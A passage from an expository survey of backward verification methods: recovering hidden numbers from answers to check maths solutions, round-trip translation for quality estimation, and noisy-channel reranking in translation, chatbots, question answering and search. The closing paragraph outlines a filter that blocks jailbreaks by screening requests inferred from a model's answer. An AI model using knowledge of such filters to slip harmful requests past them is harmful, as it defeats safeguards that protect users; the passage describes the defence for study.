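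Hiding only one number would be risky, because some numbers are irrelevant to the answer. Suppose Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, at $13 an hour, and the problem asks what she earns at the weekend. A model can recover Saturday's 10 hours from the correct answer, $169, since 169 / 13 − 3 = 10, but it can't recover Friday's 9 hours, because they don't affect the answer. RCoT has a related difficulty, because a correct solution can leave out Friday, and the comparison may then report an overlooked condition.

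In *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023) simplified the procedure and combined it with voting. Their method, FOBAR, adds a sentence that gives the proposed answer and asks for x, instead of rewriting the question as a statement. In their example, the problem is to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69.

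1. The model solves the problem 40 times. It answers 23 in 24 solutions and 21 in 16, so a vote would choose 23. That is the middle number, and the correct answer is 21.
2. The program replaces 69 with x and supplies the answer 21. All ten attempts give x = 69, because 21 + 23 + 25 = 69.
3. The program supplies 23 instead. All ten attempts give x = 75, because 23 + 25 + 27 = 75.
4. The program combines each answer's share of the votes, $P_F$, with its share of the correct recoveries, $P_B$:

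$$\text{score} = \sqrt{P_F \times P_B}$$

FOBAR chooses 21 because the score for 21 is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 1} \approx 0.63$, while the score for 23 is almost zero. A tiny constant in the formula keeps $P_B$ for 23, and therefore its score, just above zero.

The next table gives FOBAR's average accuracy on six sets of mathematical problems, using the more complex of two sets of worked examples.

| Model | Voting | Hidden numbers only | Both (FOBAR) |
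|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 83.2% | 81.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.0% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4 | 91.6% | 91.8% | 91.9% |

The combination was best each time, but its lead over voting shrank from 1.8 points to 0.3 as the models improved. Voting among GPT-3.5 Turbo's solutions gave the wrong answer on 505 problems. On 211 of these, none of the solutions had the right answer, so no check could have picked it. FOBAR reduced the remaining 294 failures to 240.

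Recovering a hidden number can also fail when the model repeats a misreading. Suppose it groups all of Rebecca's items and answers (9 + 99 + 27) / 3 = 45, instead of 3. If it misreads the problem in the same way while looking for the hidden number of bananas, it calculates 45 × 3 − 9 − 27 = 99, and the wrong answer passes. The right answer would fail, because 3 × 3 − 9 − 27 = −27. A reconstructor that sees only the solution is more likely to catch the mistake, since it never reads the sentence the model misread.

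Some hidden numbers cannot be determined uniquely. Any limit from 5,000 to 5,014 pounds would allow 83 boxes on the truck, so a model recovers 5,000 only if it assumes the load exactly reaches the limit. *ReverseMath* (2026), which hides numbers to create new problems, uses a model to screen out such cases. It also rejects problems whose remaining text reveals the hidden number. Jiang and colleagues expect irrelevant numbers to matter less when the aim is to compare answers, because such numbers probably cannot be recovered from any of the answers.

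Neither study compares the method with voting at equal compute. Weng and colleagues raised accuracy on GSM8K from 60.8% to 65.1% without voting, but voting alone reached 78.0%. On the stronger of their two main models, adding their check to voting raised average accuracy across eight benchmarks by only 0.2 points. For a problem with three numbers, checking the two leading answers ten times for each number takes 60 more generations. When Jiang and colleagues reran the method, it did worse than voting on all three of their models.

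The case for FOBAR is stronger. For a question with three numbers and two candidate answers, it needs 48 backward solutions on top of the original 10 from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues show that voting soon stops improving as more solutions are added, so using the same amount of computation for voting would probably not have closed the whole gap with FOBAR. On GPT-4, however, that gap was only 0.3 points.

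### Testing the answer against the conditions

*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a backward step that starts from the proposed answer but doesn't reconstruct anything. The model plans tests based on the problem, such as substituting the answer into an equation or checking that it lies in the permitted range. It can use programs for algebra, counting and exact arithmetic.

This step can miss flawed reasoning or an incomplete answer. If a problem requires every solution of an equation, for example, a single correct solution satisfies the equation but is incomplete. A forward step therefore breaks the working into claims, checks whether each one follows from the problem and the earlier claims, and checks whether the answer covers everything the problem requires. BiVerify accepts only answers that pass both steps. If the model revises an answer, the new version must go through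 both steps again.

Zou and colleagues tested this on 170 competition problems with seven configurations of DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini models, for a total of 1,190 attempts. The models' first answers were right in 45.6% of attempts.

| Steps used | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 119 | 15 | 54.4% |
| Forward only | 210 | 22 | 61.4% |
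| Both | 261 | 22 | 65.7% |

Adding the backward step to the forward one corrected 51 more answers without increasing the total number spoiled, a gain of 4.3 points. With thinking mode off, the gain was 10.6 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and zero for GPT-5.4 mini. In the combined system, backward checks produced a net 199 corrections and forward checks 40, but this comparison favours the backward step because it always runs first and so handles the easiest errors.

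*BiVerify* doesn't show whether the method beats voting when both use the same number of tokens. Its only voting baseline used three solutions and averaged 43.6%, below the models' first answers. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, BiVerify used about 534,000 tokens per problem after the first solution. If a full solution took 10,000 tokens, that would be enough for 53 solutions to vote on. Turning thinking on also worked better than using BiVerify with thinking off. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 88.8% right at the first attempt with thinking on, while BiVerify raised its score from 44.1% to 71.2% with thinking off. Using BiVerify with thinking on did not improve on 88.8%.

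Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, train a 4-billion-parameter model to make similar checks in both directions. The forward check tests whether each step is sufficient for the next, and the backward check works from the final answer to the conditions it must meet. Each direction works fairly well alone, and the combination works best. But the backward check uses 4,235 tokens on average and the forward check 4,114, so using both roughly doubles the number of tokens. They also find that repeating the verification and combining the scores improves accuracy, so some of the gain from adding a backward check might come from checking twice. Their main comparison is with other reward models, so it is unclear whether the method would beat majority voting with the same amount of compute.

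## What does round-trip translation show about such checks?

Round-trip translation can rank translation systems fairly well, but it is a poor way to assess the translation of a single sentence. Researchers have used and disputed it for more than fifty years, so they know its weaknesses better than those of reconstructing a question from an answer.

### Questionnaires

Social scientists adopted back-translation to check questionnaires. The psychologist Richard Brislin published an influential study of the method in 1970. In it, bilingual speakers of ten languages translated short English essays or turned the translations back into English.

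Brislin also described three ways a bad translation can look good when translated back. Two translators may share a convention for words that don't quite correspond, such as "friend" and the Spanish "amigo". The second translator may make sense of a badly written translation and silently improve it. The first translator may keep the grammar of the original, which makes the text easy to translate back but hard to understand for people who speak only the target language. Brislin therefore also considered whether people responded to the translated version as they did to the original.

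Suppose an English questionnaire about depression includes the question "Do you often feel blue?" A careless translator might write "Fühlen Sie sich oft blau?" in German, where "blau" suggests being drunk. A second translator who works word by word would translate this back into the exact original, so the error would go unnoticed. A good translator would write "Fühlen Sie sich oft niedergeschlagen?", which might come back as "Do you often feel dejected?" and so look worse than the careless translation.

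In 2017, the survey researcher Dorothée Behr compared the problems that back-translation reveals with those it misses. She found that it left real faults hidden and raised false alarms about sound translations. Many survey researchers now prefer to have several translators review the translated text directly.

### Somers and the copying problem

Free online translation services made the check popular with people with no language training. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, tested whether the check could help them choose a service. He gave five services four texts of about 100 sentences each, taken from French tourist websites and debates in the European Parliament. Each service translated every text and then translated its own output back.

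Somers used BLEU and an F-score, which both measure shared wording, to score the outward translations against existing translations and the round trips against the original texts. If round trips were a good guide to the quality of the outward translations, the two sets of scores would rise and fall together. The table gives their correlation, which is 1 when they rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

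| What the round trip should reveal | Correlation using BLEU | Correlation using F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Which of five services translates best | −0.04 | 0.61 |
| Which of six texts is easiest to translate | −0.31 | 0.59 |

For two of the four texts, the service with the best outward translation came fourth or fifth on the round trip. For the second row, Somers used a single service and compared three of the difficult texts with three easy ones (*Goldilocks*, Canadian weather forecasts and phrases for tourists). The easy texts had better outward translations, but all six had similar round-trip scores. Somers judged even the correlations of about 0.6 too weak to be useful.

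Round-trip scores were often higher than outward scores, especially when the outward translation was bad. Somers explains that the services translated word for word when they couldn't analyse a sentence, and the return trip then recovered much the same words. One service turned "tit for tat" into "melharuco para o tat", which translates "tit" as the bird, leaves "tat" in English and is meaningless in Portuguese. The return trip still produced "tit for tat". An untranslated word has a good chance of returning intact because there is no translation to reverse.

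Errors can also arise only in the return translation. "Select this link to look at our home page" became acceptable Italian, apart from a possible error in grammatical gender, but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." A reader who saw only the English would wrongly conclude that the Italian was bad.

In *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation*, Van Zaanen and Zwarts combined several translation systems to reduce the effect of any one system's errors, but still concluded that round trips can't measure translation quality.

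Somers had some doubt about his result because both of his measures reward matching words even when the sentence makes no sense. One round trip through German began "Everyone of which here delighted become us", but reused about two thirds of the original words and had a BLEU score of 0.59. He wanted to repeat the experiments with human ratings.

In 2023 Terry Yue Zhuo and colleagues traced the old negative result mainly to copying. Statistical translation systems, which neural networks have since replaced, pass unknown words through unchanged. Once the researchers removed this copying, the round-trip scores reflected the quality of the outward translations.

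Copying probably doesn't explain everything Somers saw. The German version of his garbled sentence contained no English words, so its high score came from literal translation. Also, Zhuo and colleagues studied statistical systems, whereas online services such as Babelfish relied mainly on hand-written rules in 2005.

Newer systems can also copy the source text instead of translating it. Crone, Power and Weldon (2020), in *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, examined 7,000 English sentences with machine translations into German from a 2020 competition. Some translations repeated the English sentence, mostly where it consisted of names of people, books or institutions. Translating these copies back into English left them unchanged, so their similarity to the original was perfect. Human ratings of the copies varied widely, perhaps because it is unclear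 whether a translator should leave a title such as *The Wind that Shakes the Barley* in English.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

Word matching also penalises good translations that come back in different words. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) gives the example "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly", which came back from German as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately." This round trip kept the meaning but ranked 1,947th out of 1,997 by BLEU score.

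Moon and colleagues replaced BLEU with measures based on embeddings. One of these, BERTScore, matches pieces of words by the similarity of their vectors and gives less weight to pieces that occur in many sentences. They tested BERTScore on systems from a 2019 translation competition, using Google Translate for every translation back. The table gives average agreement with human ratings over seven language pairs into English and eight from English. The last row, included for comparison, uses a human translation of each sentence.

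| Measure | Ranking systems, into English | Ranking systems, out of English | Single sentences, into English | Single sentences, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip, BLEU | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Round trip, BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| BLEU against a human translation | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Comparing meanings clearly helped on average, but the results varied widely between language pairs. For English to German, BERTScore on the round trip correlated at 0.95 with human ratings of the systems, higher than BLEU did using a human translation. For English to Chinese, BERTScore's correlation was only 0.07.

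Moon and colleagues tried eight return translators on the English–German systems. The choice of translator made little difference with a measure that compares embeddings of whole sentences, where the correlation ranged from 0.91 to 0.95. It mattered more with BLEU, where the range was 0.51 to 0.85.

A good return translator can still hide an error by repairing it. Moon and colleagues suggest this may happen when an outward translation shortens "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim" and the return translator, trained on similar news, restores the full name. Comparing meanings can't expose this omission, because the original and the return translation have the same meaning. It can't expose copying either, since identical texts have identical embeddings.

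### Why ranking systems is easier than judging a sentence

The table's single-sentence figures show how well the round trip identifies the better of two translations of the same sentence. Each figure is the share of correct choices minus the share of wrong ones, so the best round-trip figure, 0.27, means that about 63% of the choices were right, and 0.12 means about 56%. Guessing would give 50%. Even BLEU, which compares the output with a human translation, was right only about 68% of the time for translations out of English, so the task is hard for simple automatic measures in general.

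Ranking systems is easier because random errors largely cancel over many sentences. Suppose the better of two systems scores higher by $d$ on average, and each sentence's score also varies at random with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If these variations are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that the better system has the higher average over $n$ sentences is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right)$$

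where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If $d$ is a fifth of $\sigma$, the chance is 56% with one sentence, 92% with 100 and almost 100% with 2,000.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that always favours the same system. If one system copies difficult words and another translates them badly, the first gets an undeserved advantage throughout the test, and adding sentences only makes the wrong ranking more certain. This may be why Somers found so little correlation even though he used about 100 sentences per text.

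Systems of similar quality are also hard to rank, because $d$ is small. When Moon and colleagues dropped the weaker systems until only the best four remained, the correlations generally fell towards zero or became negative. Some of the high correlations for whole sets of systems therefore come from distinguishing very good systems from very bad ones.

Crone and colleagues confirm how weak the evidence from one sentence can be. They compared the English originals with their round trips using seven measures, three based on words and four on embeddings. The correlations with human ratings of the German translations ranged from 0.05 to 0.11, so even the best measure accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the ratings. For English to Chinese, the one measure they tried had a higher correlation of 0.25.

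Unreliable ratings may explain part of this. Human raters gave 87 points out of 100 to a German translation that only repeated a name, but 12.7 to one that kept the meaning of a sentence about a wrestler giving up his title. Crone and colleagues also point out that the method itself can miss errors, because the return translation can remove mistakes in punctuation, noun gender or verb endings before the English versions are compared.

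### Lost in Translation

Round-trip translation has a new use in testing language models. Developers often test models in many languages with translated mathematics problems or factual questions, which mostly measure mathematical ability or knowledge. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) proposes using round trips instead and provides a benchmark called Lost in Translation.

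They compared its scores with ratings from LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' replies. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.94. The rank correlation with the same ratings was −0.09 for a multilingual mathematics test and −0.26 for a test of regional knowledge.

The 0.94 comes from only six model variants. For $n$ models, where $D_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

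$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If two neighbours among six models swap places, the sum of squared rank differences is 2 and the correlation is $1 - 12/210 \approx 0.94$. The result therefore means the two rankings were identical except for one such swap. Only six of the 720 possible orders match this well or better, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the six variants come from three model families, each with its reasoning mode on and off, so they are hardly independent. Skorobogat and colleagues treat the figure as an indication of direction and also rely on other evidence.

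LMArena votes also depend on much more than translation, including how helpful and well written users find a model's replies in seven languages. The correlation suggests that round trips measure something users value, but it doesn't show that the intermediate translation in a high-scoring round trip was good.

The six variants made round trips through one language at a time. The main benchmark is harder because it takes each of 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages, such as Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and back to English. A language model compares the first and last English texts and deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passes if it keeps at least 80 of 100 points, so it can pass with four major errors but fails with a single critical one.

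The chains separate models clearly. Gemini 3 Flash passed 97% of the time on the three chains of well-resourced languages. On the two chains with the least-resourced languages, it passed 59% of the time and the next-best model passed 32%. But when a model fails after five translations, it is hard to tell which translation went wrong.

Skorobogat and colleagues also tested the old objections with 60 sentences chosen to be difficult for round trips, including idioms, ambiguous words and shifts between formal and casual language. The average pass rate was 41%, compared with 53% on the main benchmark, and idioms were hardest at 35%. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the main benchmark, with a correlation of 0.95. Skorobogat and colleagues conclude that language models largely overcome the old objections.

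This test can't establish that, because it compares round-trip scores with other round-trip scores. If a model scores well despite bad translations in both sets of texts, it will rank too high in both. A better test would have speakers of the intermediate languages rate the translations.

Another argument comes from reading some of the outputs. When an intermediate translation was awkward, stronger models often preserved the awkwardness when translating back, because they were instructed to translate faithfully. This makes it less likely that they silently improved the text. However, if an idiom was translated literally, a faithful back-translation can hide the error. A model that translates "Fühlen Sie sich oft blau?" back word for word restores the English question exactly.

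### M-GATE

A second benchmark, *M-GATE*, makes it easier to see which languages cause trouble. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), of the translation company RWS, tested 53 models on round trips from English through each of 29 languages. Every language gets the same 100 English texts, mostly single sentences. The model translates each text, then translates the result back in a separate request that doesn't include the original. Three small language models from different companies rate how much of the meaning is preserved, on a scale from 1 to 5.

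Current models handled many supposedly difficult features easily. In the 133 new texts that Burkert and colleagues tried, numbers, dates and idioms mostly survived the round trip. Texts about two people of the same gender exposed losses most reliably, because the reader has to infer from context who did what. The models often kept the events but left out who was involved. For instance, "She dismissed his concerns" could return as "the concerns were dismissed".

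Burkert and colleagues excluded some features as impossible to score fairly, including garden-path sentences, which mislead readers about their structure at first, as in "The old man the boat." A translator has to choose one reading, so even an excellent translation loses the effect. Lost in Translation includes such sentences among its difficult constructions, so some of its low scores may reflect the limits of the method rather than of the models.

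M-GATE also has better evidence that its scoring works. Three professional linguists rated 300 round trips through 12 languages, using the same scale as the model judges. The average human and model scores correlated at 0.78. Individual linguists agreed with each other slightly less, at 0.71. Agreement was about as good for languages with little training data as for the others, because every comparison was between two English texts.

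But the linguists didn't see the intermediate translations, so their ratings confirm only that the judges can tell whether two English texts have the same meaning. The check also requires that a good round trip indicate a good translation. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that this remains uncertain because errors in the two directions can cancel out.

They also don't show which direction of translation caused a failure. On the harder half of the sentences, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.89 for Portuguese and 0.29 for Fijian. The models may write Fijian badly, read it badly, or both. Using one return translator for all systems, as Moon and colleagues did, makes comparisons fairer, but it still doesn't show whether a particular sentence failed in the forward translation or the return translation.

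A separate test in M-GATE shows how much of a language round-trip translation doesn't test. The models had to detect grammatical errors in sentences that linguists had chosen to fool such systems. Their scores on this test had a correlation of only 0.56 with their round-trip scores. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort was the best translator but did only a little better than chance on the grammar test.

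### Finding what a translation omits or adds

A round-trip score doesn't identify which words caused a problem. In 2022 Jannis Vamvas and Rico Sennrich addressed this with contrastive conditioning, which finds omissions and additions without producing a back-translation. It examines a finished translation phrase by phrase, using both the forward probability (of the translation given the source) and the reverse probability (of the source given the translation). Translation researchers had already used the reverse probability to rerank candidate translations, and dual learning trains models for the two directions together.

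Suppose the English source is "The museum opens at nine on Sundays" and the German translation is "Das Museum öffnet um neun", which leaves out Sundays. The method looks for omissions as follows:

1. A program deletes one phrase from the source, for example "on Sundays".
2. A translation model calculates the probability of the German sentence given the full source, and again given the shortened one.
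3. If the German sentence is more probable given the shortened source, the translation has probably omitted the phrase.

To find additions, the program works in the other direction. If the German sentence were "Das Museum öffnet sonntags pünktlich um neun", it would contain the extra word "pünktlich" (punctually). The program deletes that word and checks whether the English source becomes more probable. In symbols, with $s$ for the source, $t$ for the translation, and $s^-$ and $t^-$ for the shortened versions, the two tests are

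$$\text{omission: } P(t \mid s^-) > P(t \mid s) \qquad\qquad \text{addition: } P(s \mid t^-) > P(s \mid t)$$

Only the second test uses the reverse probability. Each test compares two probabilities of the same text, so its wording affects both sides equally.

Vamvas and Sennrich used an existing translation model without training it for this task, and it was about as accurate as a detector trained specifically to find translation errors. The tests don't cover mistakes that replace one piece of content with another, such as writing "ten" for "nine", because nothing is simply missing or extra.

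### From translating to answering

A translation should contain everything in its source and nothing else, whereas an answer should add something the question lacks and may leave out most of the question's wording. An addition or omission that would be a fault in a translation can therefore be harmless, or even necessary, in an answer.

| Event | In a translation | In an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the source's wording | Usually a fault | Often fine, as in "The capital of Australia is Canberra" |
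| Leaving out the source's content | A fault | Often fine, as in "Canberra" |
| Adding content | A fault | The purpose of answering |
| Using outside knowledge on the way back | Can hide an omission | Can reveal a false answer |

The first row implies that copying is harder to control in answers than in translations. A program can often catch an untranslated sentence by identifying its language, but it can't reject every answer that repeats the question. In the last row, knowledge used to restore "Kim Jong Un" weakens a check on translations, but knowledge of capitals can help a reconstructor expose the reply "Sydney" as wrong.

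A false statement also matters differently in translation than in an answer. If a translator puts "The capital of Australia is Sydney" into German, translating it back should give the same sentence, because a translator should preserve the mistake. The same sentence is wrong as an answer, even though its question is easy to recover.

Contrastive conditioning goes wrong if we apply it to answers. Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra." Deleting "Canberra" leaves "The capital of Australia is", and the question is about as easy to recover from that as from the full answer, perhaps easier. The test for additions could therefore mark "Canberra", the only informative word, as superfluous, and it would treat the wrong answer "Sydney" the same way.

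Averaging over many questions should also help when comparing models, but it shouldn't remove bias caused by how they phrase their answers. Suppose one model answers in full sentences and is wrong 30% of the time, while another gives one-word answers and is wrong 10% of the time. The first model could have the higher average reconstruction score because its answers restate the questions, and testing both on more questions wouldn't correct the ranking.

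## What has noisy-channel scoring gained in practice?

Noisy-channel scoring has made translations more complete, chatbot replies more specific and search results more relevant. It has also slightly raised accuracy on mathematics problems, but the experiments don't show that it does so by recognising false statements. In most of these uses, a program ranks several candidates for the same input by their reverse probability, usually combined with other scores.

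### Translation

Warren Weaver suggested treating translation as a noisy channel around the time Shannon developed his theory, as *Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural Networks* (2018) recounts, but researchers didn't take up the idea until the 1990s. Early neural translation systems used only the forward probability instead.

Those translators sometimes left out part of the source. Once a model has started a fluent sentence, its own words can predict the next one so well that it hardly uses the source. To counter this, Yu, Blunsom and colleagues (2016), in *The Neural Noisy Channel*, scored each translation $t$ of a source $s$ by

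$$\lambda_1 \log P(t \mid s) + \lambda_2 \log P(s \mid t) + \lambda_3 \log P(t) + \lambda_4 |t|$$

The four terms are the forward probability, the reverse probability, how natural the translation is on its own, and its length. A separate model supplies each probability, and the researchers tune the weights on a small set of examples.

In Chinese-to-English translation, the forward model scored 23.3 BLEU (on a scale from 0 to 100) and the full combination scored 26.4. Leaving out the reverse probability removed the whole gain. However, a more standard neural translator trained on the same sentence pairs scored 25.3, so the full combination beat the best alternative by only about one point.

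Yu and colleagues read some of the outputs and found that the forward model sometimes omitted key information, which the noisy-channel version seemed to avoid. They didn't count how often this happened. For a Chinese sentence about the current focus of a police investigation, the forward model produced "these are present at the current police", while the noisy-channel translation kept the investigation. They also tested the method on shortening news sentences. Raters preferred the noisy-channel summary in 212 cases and the forward model's in 135, and rated both good or both bad in the other 294.

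In *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019) measured what each term contributes. They generated 50 translations of each sentence with a forward model, then chose among them using different combinations of scores. The table gives the BLEU score of the chosen translations. The language model supplies $P(t)$, and the right-to-left model is a second forward translator that generates its output from last word to first.

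| Scores used | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 34.5 | 28.4 | 24.4 |
| Forward and reverse | 35.1 | 28.3 | 24.8 |
| Forward and language model | 36.0 | 29.4 | 24.9 |
| Forward, right-to-left and language model | 36.8 | 30.0 | 25.4 |
| Forward, reverse and language model | 37.7 | 30.5 | 25.6 |

The reverse probability alone changed little, but it added 0.7 to 1.7 points once the language model was included. The two terms seem to correct each other. A language model favours natural sentences whether or not they match the source, and the reverse probability penalises those that don't match. Part of the gain comes from adding another translation model, since the right-to-left model achieved half to three quarters of the gain.

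The rest must come from differences between the models, because the extra terms couldn't change the ranking if one consistent model supplied every probability. The English language model, for example, was trained on 193 million sentences that had no translations. A forward translator can't easily use such data.

The reverse probability works best on finished translations. When Yee and colleagues used the full combination to choose among complete German–English translations, it gained 3.2 points over the forward model, compared with 1.9 when it guided the writing word by word.

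### Chatbots and "I don't know"

In dialogue, the third term, $\log P(a)$, has the opposite sign. Translation systems favour common outputs because common sentences tend to be fluent. Li and colleagues penalised common replies to stop their chatbot from saying "I don't know" to everything. They either subtracted a multiple of $\log P(a)$ from the forward score or reranked finished replies with the reverse probability. The subtraction also penalised ordinary fluent sentences and led to ungrammatical replies, so they applied it only to the first few words.

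On Twitter conversations, reranking raised BLEU from 4.3 to 5.2 and increased the variety of word pairs by a factor of 2.5. Human judges also preferred the reranked replies on average. But Li and colleagues had told the judges to prefer specific replies to generic ones, and the test conversations had been selected partly for being interesting. Both BLEU and the human ratings therefore favored specific replies, which the score was designed to promote.

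Many of the reranked replies are made up. When asked how long it takes to learn a drill, the ordinary chatbot replied "I don't even know" and the reranked one "Like 2 weeks ago!!", which is specific but doesn't fit the question. For "How old are you?", reranking changed the top reply of the version trained on film subtitles from "I don't know" to "Twenty-eight". A chatbot has no age, so the original reply was closer to the truth.

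The penalty treats a sincere "I don't know" exactly like an evasive one, and it can be large. About 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitles contained the phrase. Suppose that is its overall frequency as a reply, that a specific guess makes up one reply in a million, and that $\lambda$ is 1/2. The guess then gains a relative advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0045}{0.000001}} \approx 67$$

A model that gave "I don't know" 50 times the forward probability of the guess would still output the guess.

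Reranking can't help when all the candidates are dull. Four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the ordinary chatbot's replies to film dialogue. Reranking raised BLEU on that dialogue only from 1.28 to 1.44, while the subtraction, which is applied as the reply is being written, raised it to 1.74. Zhang and colleagues made the same criticism of reranking and instead trained their chatbot to write more informative replies.

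### Explaining every word of a question

Models that answer questions about a text often learn shortcuts. If a passage contains only one date, a model can answer any question beginning with "when" without reading the rest of the question. Lewis and Fan (2019), in *Generative Question Answering*, tried to prevent this by making the model account for the whole question. Given a passage $c$, it considers up to 250 phrases from the passage as answers and chooses the one with the highest value of

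$$P(a \mid c)\,P(q \mid a, c)$$

This model is given the passage, unlike the reconstructor in the basic check. If the passage gives Canberra as Australia's capital and Sydney as its largest city, the word "capital" in the question is more probable after the answer "Canberra" than after "Sydney". Leakage is also less of a problem, because the candidates are phrases from the passage rather than sentences written to fit the question.

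To test for shortcuts, Lewis and Fan trained models on about 1,000 questions whose passages contained only one item of the type asked for (a number, date or person), then tested them on passages that contained several. The table gives the F1 overlap between the phrase each model chose and the correct answer.

| Model | Numbers | Dates | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Fan's model without the question | 45.5 | 43.9 | 38.8 |
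| Better of two forward models | 42.1 | 47.8 | 38.6 |
| Lewis and Fan's full model | 67.6 | 72.5 | 61.9 |

The forward models, which predict the answer from the question, did about as well as a model that never saw the question. Here it clearly helped to score answers by how well they predict the question, and this is some of the best evidence for doing so.

The results are weaker on deliberately misleading passages, which contain an added sentence that almost answers the question. In one example, a passage about gravity on Earth ends with a sentence about how fast objects fall on Mars, and only the word "Earth" in the question rules that sentence out. The full model scored 47.3 and 57.8 on two versions of this test, compared with 46.6 and 56.0 for the best earlier system in the paper's table. It scored about 84 on the original passages, so the misleading sentences still lowered its score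 a lot. *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (2018) reports 59.7 and 67.5 for a simpler approach, which selects the most relevant sentence and gives only that sentence to an ordinary forward model.

Lewis and Fan also found that a reverse model needs training on wrong answers as well as correct ones. A model trained only on correct pairs can learn to predict typical questions well while making little use of the answer. Further training the model to assign the question a higher probability after the correct answer than after other plausible answers raised F1 from 80.1 to 83.7.

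The gain is in relevance, and in faithfulness to the passage, which may itself be wrong.

### Finding documents

Since the late 1990s, search engines have ranked documents by reverse probability, a method called query likelihood. The program estimates how probable the user's question would be if it came from each document, then ranks the documents by that probability.

Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Reranking for Multi-hop QA via Language Model Prompting*, applied this to questions that need two Wikipedia articles, such as which 1988 Christmas comedy a certain actor appeared in. Their system, PromptRank, works as follows:

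1. A keyword search finds 100 articles.
2. A language model scores each article by the probability of the question after it, and the program keeps the best five.
3. The program follows links from those articles to form pairs.
4. The language model reads each pair, followed by an instruction to write a question, and scores the pair by the probability it gives to the user's question.

PromptRank used 128 labelled questions and placed both required articles in its top ten results for 73.6% of questions. Two systems trained on about 90,000 labelled questions did so for 77.5% and 77.8%. The gap was wider for the top two results, where PromptRank placed both articles for 54.5% of questions and the other two systems for about 66%.

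Scoring in the forward direction, by the probability of the articles given the question, worked far worse. Khalifa and colleagues report a recall advantage of 60% or more for the reverse direction, which scores the question given the articles. They explain that forward scores are probabilities of different texts, so a short article can score higher simply because it has fewer words to predict, while reverse scores are all probabilities of the same question. Web pages also put questions after a text more often than before it, so the models have had more training in the reverse direction.

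A document that answers the question wrongly can rank as high as one that answers it correctly. This is acceptable in a search engine if something else checks the sources, but a reconstruction check is not followed by any such step.

### Models trained on reversed text

Yerram and colleagues used reverse scoring to choose between chatbot replies, find supporting sentences and detect harmful requests. They trained one model on ordinary text, one on reversed text and one on both, all with the design of Google's PaLM 2 models.

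For the first task, Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote 16 replies to each of the 805 requests in AlpacaEval, which cover writing, reasoning and general knowledge. Each method picked one of the 16, and GPT-4 judged whether it was better than GPT-4's own reply. The table gives each method's win rate, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long replies, and the results of a second test with replies from Mixtral 8x22B.

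| Score used to pick the reply | Gemini Pro 1.0 | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse probability, reversed-text model | 32.4 | 31.8 |
| Reverse probability, ordinary model | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Forward probability, answering model | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Forward probability, ordinary model | 24.3 | 28.7 |
| No selection, one reply | 24.4 | Not reported |

With Gemini, having the ordinary model score the question given the answer, instead of the answer given the question, gained about five points, and training on reversed text gained another three. With Mixtral 8x22B, the reversed-text model did no better than the ordinary one, and it beat the answering model's own forward score by only 1.1 points. With the smaller Mixtral 8x7B, it beat the forward score by 0.6 points. The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.5 points, so both Mixtral leads could be chance.

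GPT-4 judged each reply as a whole, and Yerram and colleagues don't report how many replies contained false statements. Reverse scoring may have helped mostly by removing replies that ignored part of the request.

The second task was to find the sentence in a news article that supports a given line of its summary. The reversed-text model scored each article sentence by the probability it gave to the summary line, and the chosen sentences had an average embedding similarity of 53.2 (out of 100) to the summary. An ordinary model that scored each article sentence by its probability given the summary reached only 9.3, and the reversed-text model reached 7.6 when it scored in that same direction. The direction of scoring therefore mattered much more than the direction of training, probably for the reason Khalifa and colleagues give for documents.

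The evaluation measured success by similarity, not by human judgements of support. A sentence can be very similar to the summary and still contradict it, as with "The minister resigned" and "The minister has not resigned".

### A filter for harmful requests

The third task resembles the jailbreak defence that infers the request from the answer, but it uses several inferred requests. GPT-3.5 first screens the user's request. If GPT-3.5 lets it through, the model answers, a reverse model writes several requests that could have led to the answer, and GPT-3.5 screens those too. If GPT-3.5 rejects more than a set number of them, the program blocks the answer.

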